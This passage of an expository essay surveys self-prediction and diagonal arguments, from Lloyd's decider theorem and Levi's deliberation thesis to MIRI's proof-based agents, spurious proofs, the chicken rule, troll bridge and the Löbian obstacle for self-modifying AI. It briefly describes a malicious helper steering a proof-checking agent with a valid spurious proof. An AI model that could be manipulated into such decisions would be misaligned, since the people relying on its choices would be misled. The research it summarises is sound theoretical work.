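| 4 | The machine prints "A". Bob reads it and chooses B. |

The post adds that Bob and the machine could be the same agent. An agent that predicts itself can hardly avoid reading the prediction, so the second case does not apply to it. If it is a rebel, its predictions must come too late or be wrong.

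The post compares Bob with two older puzzles. In the halting problem, we conclude that no perfect predictor exists. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather, most people conclude that he must somehow fail. For Bob, it is more plausible that no perfect predictor exists, because nothing seems to stop a person from reading a printout and doing the opposite.

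Once the machine has printed "A", anyone who knows Bob can predict that he will choose B. The only limit is that the machine cannot print a correct prediction itself. The post therefore goes slightly too far in suggesting that we cannot always predict what a deterministic agent will do, even if we know everything about it and its situation.

### Four ways to respond

An agent with two options can respond to an announced prediction in four ways:

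| Response | On reading "A" | On reading "B" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | "A" |
| Always B | B | B | "B" |
| Comply | A | B | both |
| Reverse | B | A | none |

Reversal is the only response without a fixed point, so it is the only one that makes every announced prediction wrong. A reverser is still as easy to understand as the other three, because anyone who knows which row describes the agent and which prediction it has read knows what it will do.

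A compliant agent causes a different difficulty. It does whatever the predictor announces, so either announcement would be correct, and studying the agent does not tell the predictor which one to make.

An agent can go against a prediction of its own decision without being stubborn. If a driver reads a forecast that she will take the bridge, and knows that a robber has read it too, she has a good reason to take the tunnel.

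With three options, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways for an agent to respond to the three possible predictions. In 8 of them, the agent always chooses an option other than the one predicted, so again no announced prediction is correct.

### MacKay, Popper and Wolpert

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, made a related argument in 1960 that does not require an agent who tries to defy the prediction. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of your brain and works out what you will do. If you come to believe the prediction, your brain changes and the description becomes outdated. The scientist may be able to allow for this and find a prediction that would be correct if you believed it. But its correctness is guaranteed only if you believe it, so you would not necessarily be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that you are not unconditionally bound to believe any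 prediction of your choice before you choose, even if an onlooker can predict you perfectly.

*Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) reports that MacKay denied any connection between his argument and Gödel's or Turing's results. His argument does differ from theirs, because it depends on how a belief affects the believer and would apply even to an agent whose choices were trivial to compute.

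The philosopher Karl Popper connected self-prediction with Gödel in two papers of 1950. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* recounts that Popper also discussed Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's eighteenth-century novel. Shandy takes far longer to write up each part of his life than he took to live it, so the longer he writes, the further behind he falls. A predictor that tried to keep a complete record of its own workings would have the same problem, because making the record adds more to be recorded. This is an obstacle to complete self-knowledge, but an agent that only needs to predict whether it will choose A or B may be able to leave out most of the details.

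The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert concluded in 2001 that no computer inside the universe can process information as fast as the universe does. He also studied *inference devices*, meaning anything that draws conclusions about the world, such as a computer or a measuring instrument. According to *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026), Wolpert's result is that for any finite inference device, there is a physical situation that forces the device to contradict its own prediction.

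A device cannot correctly answer yes or no when asked whether its answer to that same question will be no. If it says yes, it is wrong because it did not say no, and if it says no, it is wrong because it did. This is true however the device works, so neither more computing power nor a halting oracle would help. A second device could still correctly predict the first one's answer.

### Lloyd's theorem about deciders

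The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) combined these ideas with Turing's in *A Turing test for free will*. He considers "deciders", which take the description of a yes-or-no problem and answer yes, answer no or never decide. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physical process by which any decider decides, so deciders correspond to our registers.

A general forecaster would take a decider and a problem and report "yes", "no" or, if the decider never decides, "fail". Such a forecaster would answer every affirmation question, which we have seen no register can do. Giving deciders access to coin tosses or quantum computers does not remove the limit.

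The theorem rules out a prediction method that works for every decider and every problem. Lloyd adapts a saying attributed to Abraham Lincoln: we can predict some deciders all of the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all deciders all of the time. A particular decision may still be predictable.

This version also depends on deciders that may think forever, which real agents rarely can. A dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point has to fight. So Lloyd gives each decider a deadline and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. A forecaster can then always be right, because it can run the decider until the deadline and report the result. The remaining question is how long a forecast must take.

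### Forecasts with a deadline

Lloyd answers this with a diagonal argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Their result, now called the *time hierarchy theorem*, is that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time.

Suppose agents have 1,000 steps to decide, and some forecaster always predicts their decisions correctly within 900 steps. We build an agent that computes its own description, runs the forecaster on it and does the opposite of the forecast. If everything except the forecast takes 50 steps, the agent acts by step 950. The forecast is then wrong, so no such forecaster exists.

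Suppose a forecaster imitates the agent and uses five steps for each of the agent's steps, so it needs 5,000 steps in total. If the agent runs this forecaster on itself, the agent still has no result at step 1,000, and giving no answer counts as "no". If we run the forecaster separately, it imitates all 1,000 of the agent's steps, finds no answer and correctly reports "no". But if it starts when the agent does and runs at the same speed, its report comes 4,000 steps too late.

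Lloyd concludes that any general forecaster must sometimes take strictly longer than the agent it forecasts. The argument supports a slightly weaker claim, that a general forecaster cannot be much faster than the agents it forecasts. If the agent needs 50 steps for other work, the argument rules out a forecaster that never needs more than 950 steps. It does not rule out one that needs 980, because the agent would then finish at step 1,030 and miss its deadline.

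A program that simulates others need not be much slower than they are. Hartmanis and Stearns's construction takes about the square of the time allowed, but Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, notes that one program can simulate any program that runs for n^2 steps in about n^2.0001 steps. When n is 1,000, the larger exponent adds less than 0.1% to the number of steps, though in practice there would be other overhead.

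The word "sometimes" also matters, because an agent that counts to 900 and then always says yes can be forecast in a few steps. Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider, but the theorem does not show this for individual decisions. His own story about a restaurant in Santa Fe is a counterexample. For years he studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible, and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

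We would need a different kind of result to show that a particular decision has no shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its result without going through essentially every step, and he suspects that human decisions are like this. But Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that he gave examples without an exact definition, and that it is unclear how many functions satisfy a definition others proposed later.

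Lloyd ends with a test that an agent gives itself. It has four questions:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

An agent that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks that a computer's operating system could pass, since it makes decisions and has to allocate memory and time to itself. He also thinks that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. That charge is fair only if the last question is about all of one's decisions, since most people can truthfully say they predict some of them.

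### The sealed envelope

Aaronson doubts that such results protect anyone's freedom, because they do not rule out one agent predicting another. Suppose Alice has slightly more computing power than Bob. She can predict what he will do and give him the prediction in a sealed envelope, or encrypted, so that he can read it only after he has acted. Aaronson suggests that if she could do this reliably, it would change Bob's view of himself as much as reading the predictions in advance would.

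If Alice's computer in our example were ten times as fast as the agent, it would finish her 5,000-step forecast by the time the agent had taken 500 steps. The forecast can be correct if she seals it, but it will be wrong if she shows it to a reverser, however much computing went into it. Speed therefore matters only when the prediction stays hidden or the agent is not a reverser.

The arguments give no reason to think that others cannot predict an agent's decisions. For Aaronson, the open question is whether Alice could physically collect enough information to predict Bob without destroying him, which depends on quantum physics rather than computability.

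### Predictions that are usually right

A forecaster can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about Bob every time he reads its forecast. Its overall accuracy depends on how often it faces agents like him. Lloyd remarks that any fixed method must fail some fraction of the time, although better methods can make the fraction smaller. Even this claim depends on how we count programs. For machines with a one-way tape, as we saw, one method settles nearly every case.

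Predictions of people's choices are far less accurate than the one in Bob's story. Aaronson describes an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds in advance, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60% of the time. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to type any sequence of Gs and Hs and guessed each next letter from simple patterns in the earlier ones. It regularly guessed about 70% of the letters correctly.

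A person who saw such guesses in time could make them wrong by pressing the other key. We have to find out by experiment how well a predictor will do against people who don't see its guesses, because the diagonal argument doesn't cover that case.

### Does the limit explain free will?

Lloyd offers his theorems as an explanation of why we feel free. He thinks they account for a central feature of free will if it is compatible with determinism, and for the illusion of free will if it isn't. He also cites surveys in which most people regarded the world as mechanistic and still considered themselves free. The surveys did not test whether people hold both beliefs because they cannot predict their own decisions.

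Wolfram gave a similar explanation, to which the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. Krumm and Müller develop this point with a story about John Smith, a cook who chooses each morning among thousands of possible breakfasts. One evening, scientists scan him and his apartment and lock the scan in a safe with a computer that simulates what will happen. In the morning, he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The simulation gives the same result.

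If the simulation finishes before breakfast, the scientists can show John that the computer predicted his choice before he made it. If it finishes afterwards, they can still open the safe and show him that the scan was enough to determine his choice. Krumm and Müller argue that John must be free in both cases or in neither, so his freedom cannot depend on the speed of the prediction. This is a strong objection to using the deadline theorem to defend free will.

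They ask instead whether a successful simulation must contain some counterpart of John's thoughts about his wife. If it must, we could still regard those thoughts as the source of his choice. They conjecture that a universal machine typically has to imitate other machines step by step to reproduce their results. They tried several ways to make this conjecture precise but did not settle it.

Nayakar and Srikanth draw a much stronger conclusion from an argument like the one about D: free will in the strong sense, if it exists, involves an uncomputable process outside physics, which no machine could simulate. But the agent in their proof is an ordinary program that runs the predictor and swaps two answers, so the predictor's failure is not evidence that the agent contains anything uncomputable.

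### Intelligent systems and quantum controllers

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) applies a limit of this kind to an agent that predicts a chaotic environment, where small errors grow exponentially. The agent's *prediction horizon* is the longest time for which its predictions stay within a chosen margin of error. Ganguly argues that no agent can compute its own horizon for every such environment.

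The horizon is often easy to estimate in a particular case. If the error doubles at every step, an initial error of one millionth first exceeds one tenth after 17 steps. The claim can therefore only be about a general method. To prove it, we would have to show that such a method could solve the halting problem or another undecidable problem. The paper only sketches this, stating that the task "relates to the halting problem" without reducing one to the other. Even a full proof would concern how far ahead an agent can predict its surroundings, not whether it can predict its own decision.

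The paper by Wani and colleagues contains a real theorem about self-prediction, which covers predictors that receive a description of an experiment and always forecast its result by a known deadline. Suppose the laboratory's control system can, during a single run, apply the predictor to a description of an experiment and use the forecast to set a switch before the measurement. Then for every predictor there is an experiment whose result is the opposite of the forecast. Its controller gets a description of the experiment through the recursion theorem, applies the predictor to it, and sets the switch to produce the opposite result.

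Wani and colleagues propose a version that uses a single photon, but they report no experimental data. The photon enters an interferometer, which splits light between two paths and brings it together again. One setting sends the photon to the first detector, and the other sends it to the second. The controller runs the predictor, then chooses the setting that sends the photon to the detector that was not predicted. The photon has to stay in flight until the predictor has finished and the setting has taken effect. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so the predictor would have to be very fast.

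The argument does not depend on quantum physics, as the paper acknowledges, and would work just as well with a lamp and a switch. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a predictor may still be right about nearly all ordinary experiments.

A predictor that chooses its forecast at random will still be wrong, because the controller sees the forecast and does the opposite. This assumes that we judge the same forecast the controller saw. If we run the predictor again elsewhere with a fresh coin toss, the second forecast will be right half the time.

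The proposed remedy is a design called "Gödel-safe". During a run, no information may pass from the experiment's own description, through the predictor, to a control that affects the result. The design still allows ordinary feedback from sensors and lets the forecast be kept for later runs. Current quantum error-correction systems already meet this condition because they respond to measurements and do not analyze their own programs. However, the design prevents a controller from, for example, inspecting its own queue of instructions and adjusting its timing during the run.

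The design drops the second of our four premises, at least for the part of the system that acts. Wani and colleagues suggest that separate memories for programs and data could enforce this. But a program can reconstruct its own text without reading it from memory, as quines do, so separate memories would not be enough. They also suggest blocking the path from the predictor's output to the controls, which would be safer. This removes one source of failure, but does not guarantee that there is a predictor that is right about every remaining experiment.

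### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

Some philosophers hold that there is something wrong with predicting a choice while you are making it, even if you would not defy the prediction and your choice is easy to compute. Isaac Levi called this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he defends a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that while you are choosing, you should treat each of your options as a serious possibility. The strong form is that you should not assign any probability to choosing any particular one.

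Levi's main argument is about betting. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee and prefer tea. Someone offers you a bet that pays £10 if you choose tea. At any price below £10, you can take the bet, choose tea and make a profit, so your fair price is £10. If fair prices measure your probabilities, you are certain that you will choose tea. Coffee is then no longer a serious possibility. The weak thesis says that only serious possibilities are options, so you have nothing left to choose between. Levi avoids this result by denying that you should have probabilities for your own choices while you deliberate.

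The argument depends on treating the price of the bet as a measure of belief. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that being prepared to take the bet and choose tea is different from being prepared to take the bet on its own. Levi replied that while you are deliberating, both the bet and the choice are up to you, so there is no separate bet to consider. But his reply also suggests that the price reflects your control over the outcome more than any prediction of it. Levi concedes that having probabilities for your own options is not incoherent in itself, but he thinks they are useless for deciding.

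White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* gives an example of why self-predictions seem useless in deciding what to do. Suppose you think you will probably stay in bed, and you take this as a reason to get up. The more it persuades you, the less likely you are to stay in bed, so the reason disappears. Bob may be an exception, because, as the post about him points out, if he enjoys defying predictions, it is not obviously a mistake for him to take them into account.

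White also stresses that the argument covers only the choice you are making now. For example, if you expect to say something hurtful to your mother on the phone, that may be a good reason not to call her. Levi agrees that we can predict our later choices.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the philosopher Alan Hájek rejects the strong thesis even for present choices. He starts from the fact that people who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. While choosing a wine, you can surely judge that you are more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. On Levi's view, a probability you had before deliberating should vanish when you start and reappear when you finish, even if you learned nothing relevant at either moment.

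Hájek adds that the gaps in your probabilities would spread to other events. Suppose you are choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and you believe that your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. If you are not allowed to assign a probability to going to Iraq, you are not allowed to assign one to her worrying either.

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the thesis holds if we define degrees of belief by betting behaviour, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, but fails under a trivial extension of his model.

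Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that you can still make a choice even if you are certain what you will choose. You need evidence to judge whether you will do something, but deciding whether to do it takes reasons in its favour. Suppose your best friend, who knows you well, is sure that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust your friend and become sure too. You still have to weigh the reasons and decide, because being certain that you will make a decision is not the same as making it. The future can still be open, in the sense that it depends on your decision, even if you are certain what you will decide.

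This works because you do not respond to your friend's prediction by doing the opposite. If Bob's friend told him which option he would choose, however, Bob would choose the other one, so he could trust the prediction only by forgetting that he acts against predictions.

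## Agents that prove things about their own actions

An agent that has the text of its own program can try to prove for itself what it will decide. Much of the work on such agents comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, and from the online forum LessWrong. This work mostly concerns very simple agents in very simple worlds, where we can check each step of the reasoning.

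In the basic design, for each available action a, the agent searches for a proof in a theory F, such as Peano arithmetic, of a sentence of the form "if I do a, the payoff is u". It then takes the action with the best proven payoff. In the formal setting of Benson-Tilsen (2014), the agent takes a single action, and the world, a known deterministic program, then outputs a payoff. By the recursion theorem, the agent's and the world's programs can each use the other's source code.

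In F, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Suppose an agent has proved that it will not take the bus. It can then prove "if I take the bus, I arrive on time", "if I take the bus, I arrive an hour late" and "if I take the bus, I win the lottery". In general, an agent that has proved "I do not do a" can prove any payoff for a. An agent that proves its decision before comparing its options can therefore no longer compare them.

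### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how badly this can go. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The world's program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent's program is:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs in F of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
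2. On finding a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. If the search ends without one, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though it seems that it would take the $10. Let φ be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose F proves φ.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of φ, or of some other sentence that favours the $5, and the agent takes the $5.
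3. The world pays $5, so the first half of φ is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if F proves φ, then φ is true. F can carry out this reasoning about the two programs, so F proves "if F proves φ, then φ".
5. By Löb's theorem, F proves φ.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The register Y, which searched for a proof that it would affirm 0, affirmed 0 for the same reason. Nothing in the argument is false. The agent does not take the $10, so "if I take $10, I get $0" is true, but only in the way the sentence about the lottery is. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*.

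Step 2 assumes that the search is long enough to reach a proof if there is one. The usual form of Löb's theorem does not limit the length of that proof, so it leaves open whether an agent with limited time would be safe. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited time and memory, so a time limit alone does not make an agent safe.

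People also draw odd conclusions about the options they reject. If you know that you will take the $10 and you imagine taking the $5 instead, you may conclude that you would have to be blind. This does no harm, because you still take the $10. The agent's absurd conclusion is about the better option, so the agent rejects that option and never finds out that the conclusion is absurd.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the program takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that treats the two options alike could search through proofs from shortest to longest and act on whatever payoffs it finds. It would take the $10, since the true payoffs can be proved in a few lines from the world's program. But if we replace that program with equivalent ones that are harder and harder to analyze, the proofs of the true payoffs get longer while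 the spurious proofs barely do, until the agent finds a spurious proof first.

Someone else may also supply the spurious proof. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, describes an agent that checks any proof it is given and takes an action if the proof validly shows that the action is best. A malicious helper can steer this agent with a proof that contains no mistake. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger of spurious proofs.

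No real agent can be sure that its hardware will work, but this uncertainty does not always prevent the problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can often go through the whole argument on the assumption that it does. Hardware faults are also a poor guide to what a rejected option would be like. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may expect going right to be a disaster, because it pictures itself damaged, and so keep going left for no good reason.

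An agent could instead force itself to try each action occasionally. It would learn something this way, but the result of a rare, unpredictable action can differ from the result of a settled habit. For example, an employer who can read a security guard's program might let a single random theft go unpunished as a freak event, but would never hire a guard whose program regularly chose theft.

### Doing what you have proved you will not do

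In 2011, Vladimir Nesov worked out a remedy in which the agent does a if F proves that the agent will not do a. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls this the *diagonal step*. Others call it the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

If F is sound, it cannot prove "I will not do a" for any of the agent's actions a, because the agent would respond to such a proof by doing a, and F would have proved something false. The agent therefore never has to act on this rule. The same reasoning applies to a sound predictor V and its contrarian Z, except that here the agent contains both the predictor and the contrarian.

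Nesov applies the rule to *Newcomb's problem*. A predictor fills two boxes, and you may take either the second box alone or both. The first box always contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In Nesov's program, the agent outputs 1 to take the second box alone and 2 to take both:

1. Put 1,000 in the first box.
2. Run the agent. If it outputs 2, leave the second box empty; otherwise, put 1,000,000 in it.
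3. Run the agent again. If it outputs 2, pay out both boxes; otherwise, pay out only the second.

The first run is the prediction and the second is the choice. They always agree because they are runs of the same program. F can therefore prove "if I output 1, I get 1,000,000" and "if I output 2, I get 1,000" without using any facts about how the agent works. But "if I output 1, I get 0" is also true for an agent that outputs 2, because such an agent never outputs 1. An agent that found this sentence first would take both boxes, and doing so would make the sentence true.

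Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, proves that the diagonal step prevents this if the agent has a halting oracle. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal by Wei Dai. It tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting before it learned which situation it was in.) The oracle can determine at once whether F proves a given sentence, because a search for a proof halts exactly when there is one. The agent then does the following:

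1. If F proves that it will not do some action, it does that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that F proves would follow. If there is none for some action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff found.

F proves the true payoff for each action. Suppose it also proved "if I output 1, I get 42". The payoff cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000, so F would prove that the agent does not output 1. The agent would then output 1 in step 1, so F would be unsound. The same argument applies to any other false payoff for either action. So if F is sound, the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the second box alone, for 1,000,000.

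F cannot prove that the agent outputs 1. If it did, it would also prove that the agent does not output 2, and the agent would output 2. We can predict the decision only because we assume F is sound, which F cannot prove. Slepnev first wrote that a wrong prediction would make F inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. F cannot derive the oracle's replies, so it could prove something false about the agent without contradicting itself.

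### A version without an oracle

The diagonal step cannot stop F from proving what an ordinary agent decides if the agent halts, because F proves the result of every finite run. Nesov's finite version only ensures that the agent does not find a proof of its decision before it decides.

Suppose the honest proofs in Newcomb's problem each have at most 1,000 symbols. An agent that checks proofs in order of length will have found both once it has checked every proof up to that length. But it might also find a spurious proof within the same limit, such as one of "if I output 1, I get 0". Combining this with the honest proof about outputting 1, and adding a few lines, would give a proof of "I do not output 1" with at most slightly more than 2,000 symbols.

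Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks every proof of up to, say, 2,100 symbols. If a proof shows that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action. If F is sound, no such proof exists, and therefore no spurious proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer exists either. The agent then compares the true payoffs and takes the second box alone. F only needs to be consistent for this to work, because the agent's run is finite. If F wrongly proved that the agent would not output 1, it would also prove that the agent did.

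The same check repairs the agent with the two bills. In the argument from Löb's theorem, a proof of φ made φ true because it led the agent to take the $5. With the check, if the agent's search could find a proof of φ, that proof would combine with the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 to give a short proof of "I do not take the $10". The check would then make the agent take the $10 and receive $10, so φ would be false.

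The length limit is part of the agent's program, and the LessWrong user endoself objected that raising it might make the honest proofs longer. We would then have to raise the limit again, and this might never end. Nesov replied that this does not happen in the Newcomb example, where the honest proofs do not depend on the agent's program. He agreed that it could happen elsewhere, and that the method needs a bound on the honest proofs that still holds after we raise the limit. Someone therefore has to find such a bound for each new problem.

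Garrabrant described another gap in the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of part of *Embedded Agency*. The diagonal step works as intended if the prover derives the obvious consequences of what it has proved. A prover that produces theorems at random might prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take $5". The diagonal step would then not trigger, and the spurious argument could succeed.

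Proofs about other agents can also get past a safeguard. A reader, Gurkenglas, proposed that the agent treat each of its actions as having a tiny chance of happening, so that it could never rule one out. Garrabrant answered with an example in which you and an exact copy of you each choose between the two bills, and both get nothing if you choose differently. Even if you ignore any proof about your own choice, you can still prove that your copy takes the $5, and taking the $10 then looks worthless. Gurkenglas replied that the copy's choice must have the same tiny chance of going the other way, so you cannot prove that your choices will match. This may well rescue the proposal here, but only because we know where the copy is and have given it the same safeguard.

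A reader called Shmi raised the more basic objection that an agent that knows what it will do has no reason to consider anything else. It could examine its program, see that it takes the $10, and stop. Nesov replied that an agent that has worked out a prediction still cannot assume its situation is real, because the situation may be a hypothetical one that its own response makes impossible. The agent doesn't have to comply with a prediction, and if it does the opposite of what is predicted, a sound analysis of it will never produce a prediction before it acts.

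Reversal has a drawback, however. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma in which an agent that does what it has proved it will do is vulnerable to spurious proofs, while an agent that may do the opposite is vulnerable to the *troll bridge* problem. In this problem, the agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. But if it crosses and F is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent crosses only if the diagonal step makes it cross or if it has proved that crossing is worth more than staying. Let χ be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

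1. Suppose F proves χ, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. If the diagonal step made it cross, F had proved that it would not cross. If a proof of a better payoff made it cross, that payoff and χ cannot both be right, so F again proves that it does not cross.
3. F also proves the result of the agent's finite run, which is that it crosses. So F is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
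4. Therefore, if F proves χ, χ is true. F can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves χ.

If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof of χ and does not cross the bridge. But if F is consistent, as we assume when we use it, the bridge is safe.

### Weak predictors and strong agents

Agents sometimes benefit from being predictable. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that can prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates, and if I defect, the other player defects" has a good reason to cooperate. Nesov therefore aims to prevent short proofs of "I cooperate" while leaving conditional sentences like this one provable. Critch's version of Löb's theorem makes some cooperation of this kind possible between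 agents that write proofs about each other in limited time.

The hardest case in Nesov's post is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. LessWrong users call it "agent simulates predictor". The agent can run the predictor and see its prediction. Whatever the prediction is, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the second alone, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out even with little computing power, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000, although a simpler agent that could not run the predictor might have got $1,000,000.

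Nesov suggests a predictor that tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and predicts two boxes if it finds no proof. A prediction of one box is then always right. The agent gets a new diagonal step: if it proves within a small number of steps that the predictor will predict one box, it takes both. Taking both would make that prediction wrong, so the agent cannot find such a proof within those steps. It may still be able to prove "if I take one box, the predictor predicts one box", and act on that. Nesov hoped that this would leave the agent simple enough for the predictor to analyze.

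Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply predict that an agent with such a rule takes two boxes. Dai pointed out that if the predictor does predict one box, the agent can prove this by simulating the predictor, and he did not see how the diagonal step could prevent that. Nesov answered that the agent decides before it has spent enough steps on a simulation. Dai also asked how the agent can tell which parts of the world are opponents whose behaviour it should make unpredictable to itself. Nesov replied that the post collects uses of one trick and does not offer a complete decision procedure.

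Nesov's idea of deciding early seems right, since the weak predictor can foresee a choice that takes little computation. But the agent has to know when to stop thinking, and working that out also takes computation. The post contains no proof that both the predictor and the agent settle on one box, and Nesov listed finding one as an open problem.

In the agent simulates predictor problem, extra computing power hurts the agent that has it. "Diagonalise" also has a newer, looser use, for cases in which extra computing power helps. The LessWrong post *Diagonalization* (2025), by the user habryka, describes an agent that can predict, with little computation, everything a weaker agent will do, including how the weaker agent will react to attempts to predict it. The stronger agent can then treat the weaker one as part of its environment and choose the move with the best result, which habryka calls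 diagonalising against the weaker agent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the stronger agent would foresee rock and play paper.

That kind of outpredicting needs no self-reference, whereas Nesov's agent contradicts predictions about itself. The post traces the word to Nesov, but habryka is unsure whether others use it the same way and asks for a better term. The post also argues that two agents cannot both predict each other perfectly, because that would cause an infinite regress. This holds if each agent must finish simulating the other before choosing, but two agents that always play rock can easily predict each other.

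### Trusting a later self

So far, the agent has made a single decision. An agent with longer plans has to rely on decisions it has not made yet. Demski and Garrabrant note that you might plan your driving route through a new city in advance but leave the details to your future self. This is harder to justify if your future self will be much more intelligent, because you cannot work out its decisions beforehand to check them.

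Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building other agents very like themselves, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The most straightforward version runs into what they called the *Löbian obstacle*. This obstacle arises when an agent that acts only if F proves the action is safe considers building a successor that uses F and the same rule.

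1. The successor will do b only if F proves "b is safe".
2. To approve the successor, the first agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. So it needs the principle "if F proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every action b.
4. By Löb's theorem, F proves this for a particular b only if it also proves that b is safe.

If F proved the principle for every b, it would prove that every action is safe, including those it can prove are dangerous, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent agent can therefore use the principle only for actions that F already proves are safe. The agent would have to check each of its successor's possible actions itself, which defeats the purpose of having a successor.

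This problem arises even when the successor is no cleverer than the agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent that wants to rewrite its own program cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. It has the same difficulty with next week's version of itself, even if nothing changes.

### Weaker kinds of trust

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let F1 be the theory F with the extra axiom "if F proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, let F2 add the same kind of axiom about F1, and so on. An agent that uses F3 can approve a successor that uses F2, which can approve one that uses F1, which can approve one that uses F, where the chain ends. Each successor can prove less than the agent that built it, although successors are usually meant to be more capable.

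Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents. As *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes them, each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's power to prove things falls below a level fixed at the start. But agents that always trust their successors can fall into the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's self will act only in ways that ensure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait until tomorrow. As a result, the button is never pressed. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a good account of self-trust has to avoid both the inconsistency of agents that trust their own proofs outright and the endless delay that can result when agents trust their later selves without a reason. The results they knew of in 2019 covered only limited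 kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

Another approach is to change the logic of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three assumptions that lead to Löb's theorem once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs:

- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a conditional.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
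- It believes every theorem of the logic.

The standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three, and they also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. They become inconsistent when they allow self-referring sentences. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to weaken at least one of the assumptions, so its agents lack some ability that agents in the standard models have.

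An agent might also examine each change separately instead of relying on general trust. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests that it might have to treat some parts of its program as off limits. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, lets a running system change even the rules by which it interprets programs, as long as each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker accepts. In Amin's example, the system may start to treat a number in front of other numbers as an instruction to multiply, because this gives meaning to expressions that had none and leaves the others unchanged. The expression (2 3 4) then yields 24, while (+ 1 2) still yields 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The system avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to accept that whatever a later version proves is true. However, someone has to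 supply a proof for every change, and the proofs guarantee only what the checker's rules require. In this example, they guarantee that existing programs keep their meaning, but not that a change is an improvement.

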